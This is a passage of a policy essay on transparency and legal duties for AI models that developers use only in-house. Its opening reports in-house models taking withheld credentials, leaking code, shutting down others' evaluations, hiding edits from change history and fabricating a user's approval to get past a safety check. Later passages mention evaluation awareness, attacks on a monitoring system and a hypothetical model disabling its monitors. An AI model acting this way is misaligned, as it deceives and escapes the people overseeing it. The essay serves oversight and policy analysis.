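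The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. One version searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. Another posted internal code on a public website, which an employee had not wanted. When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, the model shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user. In rare cases, the model tried to hide what it had done, for instance by keeping its unauthorised edits out of a file's change history.

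Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave these versions to staff. Its explanation is fairly convincing. The serious incidents happened in long sessions on computers with network access, conditions that its automated tests imitate badly. They were also rare, so a short test was unlikely to produce one. A review by only a few people cannot reproduce the variety of tasks that a whole company will set. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and has said it will repeat it for future models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a section on review before internal deployment.

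The card for Fable 5.1 also covers in-house behaviour, this time mostly for the final snapshot and one close to it. In one case, a safety check required a user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved. In another, it started a second agent and instructed it in the user's name, falsely claiming that the user had written the text the agent was to post. An automatic safeguard blocked that command. Anthropic reports attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a company where AI does much of the work, even that low rate could mean many attempts, so a total would be more informative.

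OpenAI's and Google's cards have much less on the subject. Pistillo cites OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, as examples of companies testing whether a model can automate AI research. The results are useful because this ability matters most inside the developer, but they cover what staff could do with the model, not when they began using it, which versions they had or what went wrong. Length explains part of the difference, since Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages, which left little room for an account of the model's months in-house.

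Anthropic reports more incidents from inside the company than its competitors do, but this doesn't show that its models behave worse there. A company that looks harder for incidents will usually find more of them.

### A card for a model the public could not use

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic published a system card for without making it generally available. The company said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generation for wider release. It tested the model to the same standard as a public one, even for dangers that the restricted release made less likely. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

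The card has traces of a format designed for launches. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it renamed a section previously called "Release decision process", partly because it had not released the model and partly because risk assessments also inform decisions about whether to continue training. The second reason would apply to any in-house model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, says in *Claude Mythos* that the model is the first, other than OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, to be initially withheld from the public entirely. That claim is too strong if it includes research models such as Gopher, but developers had rarely withheld a finished commercial model because of what it could do.

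The Mythos Preview card is only limited evidence of what companies would publish about purely internal models. Anthropic gave the model to partners mainly so that they could secure important software. That was probably deployment under SB 53, so a transparency report was probably due the same day. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published a card if only its staff had used the model.

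The case weakens two excuses for not publishing. Anthropic completed a very detailed card within six weeks of the first internal use, so a developer can finish one before a general release. It also published the card for a model it considered too dangerous to sell, which suggests that dangerous abilities justify withholding some details rather than the whole card.

### Models known only by their results

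The public sometimes hears of an unreleased model when its developer announces something the model has achieved. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used elliptic-curve cryptography standards. The US National Security Agency had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. The model traced them to an ordinary random number generator in less than half an hour.

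Readers of an announcement like this learn that a capable model exists and what it did in one especially successful case, but not how often it fails, what access it has to the company's systems or whether it has caused any incidents. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 a little over three weeks later. If the internal model was an early version of Fable 5.2, its system card followed fairly soon, but if it was a different model, Anthropic may never publish a card for it.

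The non-public Anthropic model behind the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture also became known through a success. OpenAI's internal research model became known because it helped break into another company. Neither case is a good guide to what happens in-house, because companies choose which successes to announce and can keep most failures private unless outsiders are affected or notice.

### Whether a card should wait for the launch

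The most practical reason for waiting until launch to publish is that the model is still changing. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after seeing how it behaved in-house, and considers the final version greatly improved. A full card for the February version would have been out of date by April, and writing it would have taken specialists away from testing. Some tests are also slow. Trials with human experts take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot even for the card it published at launch.

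Yet the February version was the one with access to Anthropic's computers that month, so its faults are the ones that matter to someone worried about internal deployment, even if no customer ever encounters them. Developers already correct cards after publishing them, so Anthropic could revise an early card too. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from another model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected a mistaken description of how it had graded a benchmark.

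A better argument for waiting is that early findings can be falsely reassuring. If Anthropic had published the conclusions of its 24-hour review on 24 February, readers would have learned that the model had no apparent misaligned goals and refused to steal its own weights. The more worrying evidence came only from weeks of use. Early findings should therefore be presented as incomplete, but this is a weak reason to publish nothing, because the company relied on the same findings when it gave the model to its staff. It had already compiled them into a single recommendation for its research leaders, so publishing a page or two based on that document, followed by a full card at launch, would have taken little extra work.

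Security is a stronger reason for secrecy about details. A card could help thieves by confirming that a company has weights worth stealing, and it could help a malicious insider by describing gaps in the company's monitoring. The first danger seems small, since thieves can assume that every leading developer has a better model than those it sells. The second is serious, but it continues after launch, and companies handle it by leaving the details out. Knowing when staff began using a model would not help anyone attack it.

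Companies also have competitive reasons to withhold information before launch. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4. The GPT-4 entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, part of a project that scores developers on their openness, quotes part of that explanation, though it gives OpenAI a point for describing how it reduced erotic text in the training data. A company that publishes benchmark scores for an unreleased model reveals how far ahead it is, which could push competitors to hurry. Its customers might also put off buying the current model. These are reasonable grounds for withholding scores and training methods until launch, but they hardly apply to a list of in-house incidents. A company that announces its unreleased model's discoveries has also already given competitors much of the information that benchmark scores would.

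Waiting until launch to publish also delays outside criticism. Two days after Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz cited METR's days-old estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. A day later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by LessWrong member cheema (2026), examined the system card's figures on how often the model behaves differently because it treats a situation as a test. Anthropic had found signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from its main behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but according to cheema it had barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Both criticisms concern whether staff can safely rely on the model for the company's own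 work, and by the time outsiders could make them, Anthropic's engineers had already used it for major software projects.

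## Disclosure between launches, and who can check it

METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so it did not have to wait for a launch. Periodic risk reports, filings for investors and complaints from employees can also reveal facts about a model that no customer can use. But the company usually controls the evidence, so outsiders need its cooperation or a legal power to demand records before they can check a claim.

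### Risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the models Anthropic has at the time, including some it uses only in-house, whereas a system card describes one model. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that the February version relies on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals instead of hard commitments, so Anthropic could probably change the schedule without breaking any law.

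The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the 186-page document, Anthropic raised its rating for two of four dangers, though neither went above "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

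Two of the disclosures concern use inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has a model called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. This is a real example of variant B. Anthropic also admitted that its filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so SB 53's incident rules would probably not have required a report.

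Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these documents but now thinks Anthropic reveals a lot that it did not have to (*Anthropic Risk Report*). His view presumes that the company is not silently omitting the worst, which an ordinary reader can't test.

METR can partly test it, because Anthropic lets METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

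The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was probably not false, since the company's best guess was below two, but it left out an important doubt. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be hard to apply here because it has a good-faith exemption and because a claim about the speed of research is only indirectly a claim about catastrophic risk.

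METR's review appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the report. By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1, and it launched Fable 5.2 four days later. METR's review of the first risk report did not appear until May and was harsher. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

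OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a regular report of this kind. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered agents inside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for one month in early 2026. Its timing did not depend on any release. METR stated that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But the report was a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

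### Disclosure to investors

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and main risks. Once listed, it must file annual and interim reports and announce certain events within days. It may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

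In an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Fable 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automated research. Both statements can be true, because the card covered one model and the filing covered its expected successors, but someone who read only the card would have missed the more important conclusion.

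Investors have reason to care about such a threshold, since it could lead to costlier safeguards, slower releases or new regulation.

Securities law may also require an announcement where AI law does not. SEC rules adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a listed developer's best in-house model, the company would probably have to tell the public, even though SB 53 requires no report until someone is hurt. The US Attorney General can delay such an announcement to protect national security or public safety, and might well do so here.

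Materiality is a poor measure of danger, though, because it concerns what matters to shareholders. A model that sabotages its successor matters to them mainly if it threatens the company's income or reputation, or exposes it to legal liability. Materiality also depends on the company's size, so an incident that is material for a developer with no other business might be trivial next to the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent.

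The law also does not require a company to disclose every material fact. Silence is generally lawful unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the silence makes another statement misleading. A company can describe its risks in general terms, for example by warning that its models may behave unexpectedly, without mentioning any particular model.

Accountants audit a company's financial statements, not its claims about models, and SEC staff can question a filing but don't test the technology. Lawsuits are a stronger check, because people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. This gives the company's lawyers good reason to be careful, at least about what it chooses to say.

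A private company such as OpenAI does not file these regular reports. Fraud rules apply when it sells shares, but it can give investors information in confidence. If the hypothetical company were private, its investors might learn about the model in variant B from a presentation that nobody else saw.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees were working in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings, though it can require some redactions.

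Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". It explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. This gives readers a second opinion, but they often have to trust the evaluator instead of checking the evidence.

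METR's assessment of research acceleration depended heavily on such trust. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa notes that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

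METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access. Outsiders rarely have those dates or the scores, so they could not have reproduced the comparison.

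Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. After considering the rest of the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

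METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

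The public benchmark results fit anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. The case for "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe which evidence it had to leave out.

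Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. Withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since it competes with other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

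Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about AI and its risks. Even with its redactions, METR's assessment was a considerable improvement on relying on the companies' own information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, as shown in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

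| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Its findings, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, one of which covers internal deployment, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information |
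| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests | Findings about released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor training runs | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on Transluce matters most for internal deployment. Transluce's staff can examine an in-house model, including its written reasoning, but they can publish findings only about released models, so if they found that an internal-only model was deceptive, they could not tell the public. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read them.

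Apollo's terms are better in this respect, because Apollo will report on whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a month, Apollo could not report this without logs or formal confirmation from OpenAI, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

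In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so Altman's promise is still unmet.

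The new terms improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. Earlier evaluations also often began when a model was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

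Evaluators learn more by testing a safeguard than by reading about it. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its in-house agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities that a regulator would probably not have found by reading OpenAI's description of the system.

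### Voluntary testing by governments

Government institutes can test models for dangers that private evaluators are less able to judge. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says the American and British institutes have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and describes giving them access for ongoing tests.

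But access depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The decision reportedly caused concern in the British government. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so the refusal broke no British law. An institute that relies on consent also has to be careful about criticising a developer, because it may need that developer's permission to test the next model.

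### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

An employee may know about an unreported danger but not be allowed to discuss it. The laws differ in which people they protect and what those people may report.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
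| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any role | A breach of state, federal or local law | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any role | A breach of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Government bodies and supervisors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others | A breach of the EU AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

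SB 53 protects only the small group of employees who are "responsible" for safety risks, which may not include an engineer who notices that an in-house agent is hiding changes from its reviewers. California's general law helps if the engineer reasonably believes that the company has broken a rule. But SB 53 sets few rules about how a company may use a model, so what the engineer sees may be dangerous but lawful. The Illinois law is better for such a case because it also covers public danger, though it may not protect staff who work in other states.

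Large developers in California must also give safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company has to update the person who made the report monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This is useful if lower-level managers have ignored a warning, but much less useful if the directors chose to keep quiet.

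The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive can protect whistleblowers despite the dispute over whether in-house use counts as market placement. An engineer in Dublin who reports that the company never filed a model report doesn't need to prove a breach, only to have had reasonable grounds for believing that the information was true and within the directive's scope. The directive would probably not help an engineer whom the company dismisses in San Francisco.

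US securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Reporting a false statement about an in-house model in an investor filing might qualify. The same statement in a confidential summary for California would not ordinarily mislead investors, because they never see it.

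### How a regulator could catch a false summary

Suppose that in April 2027 the hypothetical company's safety team tests its in-house model 200 times, and in six of the tests the model disables its monitoring. In the internal-use summary due on 1 May, the company tells Cal OES that testing raised no significant concerns. An official reading the summary would have no particular reason to doubt this.

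Cal OES could compare the summary with the company's other statements. In variant A, the company might describe the six failures in its September system card, but in variant B there is no card. If the Dublin office uses the model and the company accepts that EU law applies, the AI Office should already have a model report with evaluation results, but Cal OES has no right to see it. Even with a copy, Cal OES might be unable to tell whether the report and the summary described the same model, because SB 53 does not require names or dates in the summary.

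New York could make such comparisons easier by using its rule-making power to require names and dates. It could also ask for a numbered list of every assessment with its main result. An official can spot a missing assessment in a list much more easily than they can spot an overly reassuring sentence. The company could still falsify the list, but it would have to make a specific false claim instead of a vague one.

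The August risk report suggests that a stronger way to check an internal-use summary is to compare it with the assessment behind it. METR could see how Anthropic's public wording differed from its private estimate because it had read both versions. The Illinois auditor should be able to get both the summary and the assessment, but audits don't begin until 2028. An embedded evaluator could make the comparison in May 2027 if the company showed it the summary. But the evaluator's contract might prevent it from telling the state what it found, and SB 53's whistleblower rules protect the company's own employees, not the evaluator's.

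The safety team has the best chance of noticing the problem early. Its members know about the six failures, and SB 53 protects them if they go to the Attorney General. But they may never see what the company filed, especially if its lawyers wrote the summary. Regulators could ask that the person who led the tests sign the summary, which would ensure that at least one protected employee had read it. If that person complained, the Attorney General could open an investigation and subpoena the test records.

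## Whether legal duties should begin before release

An official can check a summary of a model's internal use against the tests behind it only if a law requires the summary. California's law does, but it does not require the most detailed documents about a model until the developer releases it, and European law does not require them until the developer places the model on the market. Several American proposals would extend fuller duties to the period when a model is used only in-house, and one would ban some in-house models.

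The argument for earlier duties has four premises:

1. Some severe harms can occur before release.
2. Duties triggered by release come too late for those harms.
3. Voluntary disclosure will not fill the gap.
4. Lawmakers can define and enforce an earlier duty at acceptable cost.

Most of the disagreement is about how burdensome a duty would be, which varies greatly between duties. Telling a regulator about an in-house model takes little effort, so fairly weak evidence of danger can justify requiring it. Making a company wait before using a model is a much heavier burden and needs better evidence.

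### Severe harm before release

An in-house model could hurt outsiders if a thief copies it, an employee misuses it or it acts on its own. The Hugging Face break-in, in which an unreleased OpenAI model played the largest role, showed that a model can attack another company before release.

The best objection to legal duties before release is that no known incident inside a developer has seriously hurt anyone. Laws written now would target harms that are mainly forecasts, and might target the wrong ones. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

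This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the danger, but a duty to disclose is one of the few ways to improve those estimates. If several years of reports showed that in-house models caused little trouble, legislators could repeal the duty. Without such a duty, legislators learn mainly from incidents that outsiders happen to notice. This argument is much weaker for bans and waiting periods, which impose large burdens before the evidence arrives.

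### Why release may be too late

A duty triggered by release would start 212 days after staff begin using the model in variant A of the hypothetical case, and would never start in variant B. Even a thorough check at launch can miss the versions that had problems during internal use. For example, nearly all the significant incidents Anthropic counted while using Mythos Preview internally involved versions earlier than the one it launched.

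One objection is that other law already applies to models used in-house. A developer whose agent damages someone's computers may have to pay whether or not the model is for sale, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop of one proposed federal framework.

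Liability is useful but has limits here. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, so the prospect of paying damages would not deter the developer enough. People harmed by a stolen model might never trace the harm to its source. Lawsuits also come too late to give regulators information before an accident.

California, New York and Illinois already impose some legal duties before release, since their frameworks and confidential summaries cover internal use. People still disagree about how much further the law should go before release.

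### Why voluntary disclosure may not be enough

Anthropic's risk reports and the access it gives METR go well beyond what any American statute requires. A critic could argue that a legal duty would make such disclosure worse, because lawyers who fear penalties would cut each document down to the required minimum.

The cautious wording of the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53 is some evidence for this. But the law did not have that effect on Anthropic's system cards, since Anthropic published the very long one for Mythos Preview three months after SB 53 took effect.

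The bigger problem is that voluntary disclosure varies between companies and can stop at any time. Anthropic reportedly declined to let a British government institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and OpenAI lets Transluce publish findings only about released models. A company with something alarming to report has the most reason to stay silent. A legal minimum would matter most for that company and would not stop others from disclosing more.

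### Whether an early duty is worth its cost

The most common objection to legal duties before release is that they would burden research. Researchers change models constantly, and if each change needed paperwork, they would run fewer experiments, including safety experiments. A sensible duty would therefore exempt small experimental models and apply to each larger model as a whole rather than to each experiment on it.

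The cost of outside evaluation can be roughly estimated from METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic, which took about half a person-year of work. Three such studies a year would take about one and a half person-years. A full evaluation would also have to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but even ten times as much work would be a modest expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The company's staff would also spend time answering questions, and delay could cost the company more than the evaluation or the staff time.

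A shortage of evaluators may be harder to solve than the expense. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an evaluation requirement works only to the extent that evaluators can keep up with new models. It suggests that government staff might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private evaluators, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models.

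Another objection is that a duty beginning before release has no clear starting point. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it, without any event that clearly counts as deployment. That is true, but companies still decide when to give staff access. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour review before giving it to more staff, and METR was able to date in-house models by when most employees got access. A law could start the duty on that date, although the choice would be somewhat arbitrary, as is a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

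Leaks are a more serious worry. A government file on every unreleased model would attract spies, and an agency may guard it less well than the developer would. The risk depends on what the file contains. A copy of the weights would be worth stealing, but a thief would have little use for test results or the date when staff got access. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises under restrictions on copying and taking notes. Kwon and Casper cite banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as fields where regulators check confidential information without publishing it.

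The last objection is that rules that bind only American developers would help foreign ones. Filing a confidential report would barely slow a company down, so it would give rivals almost no advantage. Security duties might protect an American lead, because a rival that stole a model's weights could quickly catch up. The objection is much stronger against waiting periods. Each wait would shrink the American lead, and repeated waits could eliminate it unless foreign governments imposed them too.

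On balance, all four premises seem to support a duty to notify, keep records and admit outside evaluators, but they support a mandatory pause much less clearly.

### Three gaps and how to close them

Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found the same three gaps in different forms. They described possible remedies but did not recommend a particular one.

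The scope of the rules is unclear. A system that helps build its successor is both doing real work and part of research, so a company can choose the description that suits it. One remedy is to base coverage on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. These criteria reflect the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of how it uses the system.

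A numerical limit would be easier to check. Kwon and Casper suggest one on cumulative inference compute, the total computation spent running a model after training. The limit would also cap how much a company could use a model before complying. But computation is a crude measure of risk because it does not reflect what the model has permission to do.

Fixed checks also work poorly for systems that keep changing. Between two assessments, a company can make a model much more capable through a series of changes, each of which it calls minor, and staff can split the model into several versions that develop separately.

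A law could instead require a new assessment when a model shows a particular ability, is used for riskier work or causes a pattern of incidents. It could also require continuous records of changes and tests, with regular inspections. Nuclear regulators go further and station inspectors at plants. An ability trigger gives companies a reason to train models not to show the ability in tests, and inspectors need enough expertise to understand what they see. Continuous records are probably the most useful option for the effort involved, because careful developers keep many of them anyway and investigators can use them after an incident.

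The third gap is that regulators lack information. They need details of an in-house model's computation, abilities and use to know whether a law covers it, but they may have no power to demand those details until they know it does. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential summaries by adding the underlying test data and methods, and by setting procedures to follow when a company reports an alarming result. They also complain that no state verified what companies report, which Illinois partly addressed six months later by enacting audit requirements.

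Possible enforcement measures include fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent in-house systems, and a bar on releasing models until the company's internal use complies. The bar on release is attractive because regulators can see when a model is released. In variant A, the company would have to account for its seven months of internal use before it could sell the model. In variant B, the bar would work only if it also applied to the company's other products.

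Kwon and Casper argue that AI systems used in-house should face the same safety and security requirements as comparable systems used by customers. This is right for security, but less so for filters and refusals, which exist mainly to control anonymous users. In-house agents with access to the company's code need closer monitoring than customers' agents do, so some internal rules should be different.

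### Five triggers on the test case

The choice of trigger can move the start of a duty by many months. Suppose the hypothetical company starts training on 1 September 2026, uses computation at a constant rate and finishes on 29 January 2027. As before, staff start using the model on 1 February. The company first tests the model's ability to automate research on 10 March, and by its own count AI does half of the company's research from 1 June. The table shows when a duty would start under a simple rule for each kind of trigger, with release for comparison.

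| Trigger | Example of a rule | When the duty starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The company supplies the model to customers | A: 1 September 2027; B: never | Misses in-house use |
| Training compute | Training passes 10^26 operations | 21 October 2026 | Tracks danger only loosely |
| Measured ability | A test shows that the model can complete a research project unaided | 10 March 2027 | The company chooses when to test |
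| Extent or length of use | Staff have used the model for 30 days | 3 March 2027 | A new version may restart the count |
| Share of research | AI does half of the company's research | 1 June 2027, by the company's count | No agreed measure |
| Fixed calendar | An evaluation every 120 days from 1 January 2027 | 1 May 2027 | A model may go unexamined for months |

Training compute gives the earliest warning, 103 days before the model is in general use. Developers plan it and can measure it, which makes disputes less likely. But as training methods improve, new models below the compute threshold may be as dangerous as older models above it.

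Legal duties could begin when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. This trigger is the closest to what people fear, but a company could delay the duties by delaying the test, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A law that used this trigger would have to specify when companies must test and who checks the results.

A time limit is simple, but a month of light use counts the same under it as a month of running the company's experiments. Limits based on the number of users or on computation have similar faults.

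The share of research done by AI is the most relevant trigger for anyone worried about AI improving itself. It also applies to the company rather than to a single model, so a company that passed the threshold with one model would already have the duty when its next model arrived. But the share is very hard to measure. Even with unusual access to Anthropic's data, METR could estimate the related speed-up only within a wide range. The share would work better as a figure companies must report than as a threshold for other duties.

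A fixed calendar is hard to evade, because relabelling a model or splitting it into versions does not change the evaluation date. But the first evaluation in the example would come 89 days after staff got access, and a 120-day cycle could entirely miss an in-house period as short as Mythos Preview's.

A combination would probably work best. The rules would use training compute to determine which developers and models they cover. Developers would have to send a short confidential notice when most of their staff got access to a model. Full evaluations would take place on a fixed schedule, with an extra one after a large jump in ability. In both variants, the hypothetical company would send its notice by 1 February and face its first evaluation by 1 May.

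### What the live proposals use

| Proposal | What starts its main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developing an advanced system for use in commerce; for the ban on non-compliant deployment, leaving the developer's custody | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to a Senate committee; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute, with revenue and spending tests | In House committees; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
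| Massachusetts Senate plan | A fixed calendar, with an ability test for in-house models in risk reports | In talks between the two chambers; lapses after 5 January 2027 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Being a covered developer; AI's part in research is what it must disclose | Published proposal |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Having a much stronger model, before it helps build the next | Outline for legislation |
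| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Listed abilities | Introduced in September 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Fixed dates | Signed and voluntary |

#### The federal bills

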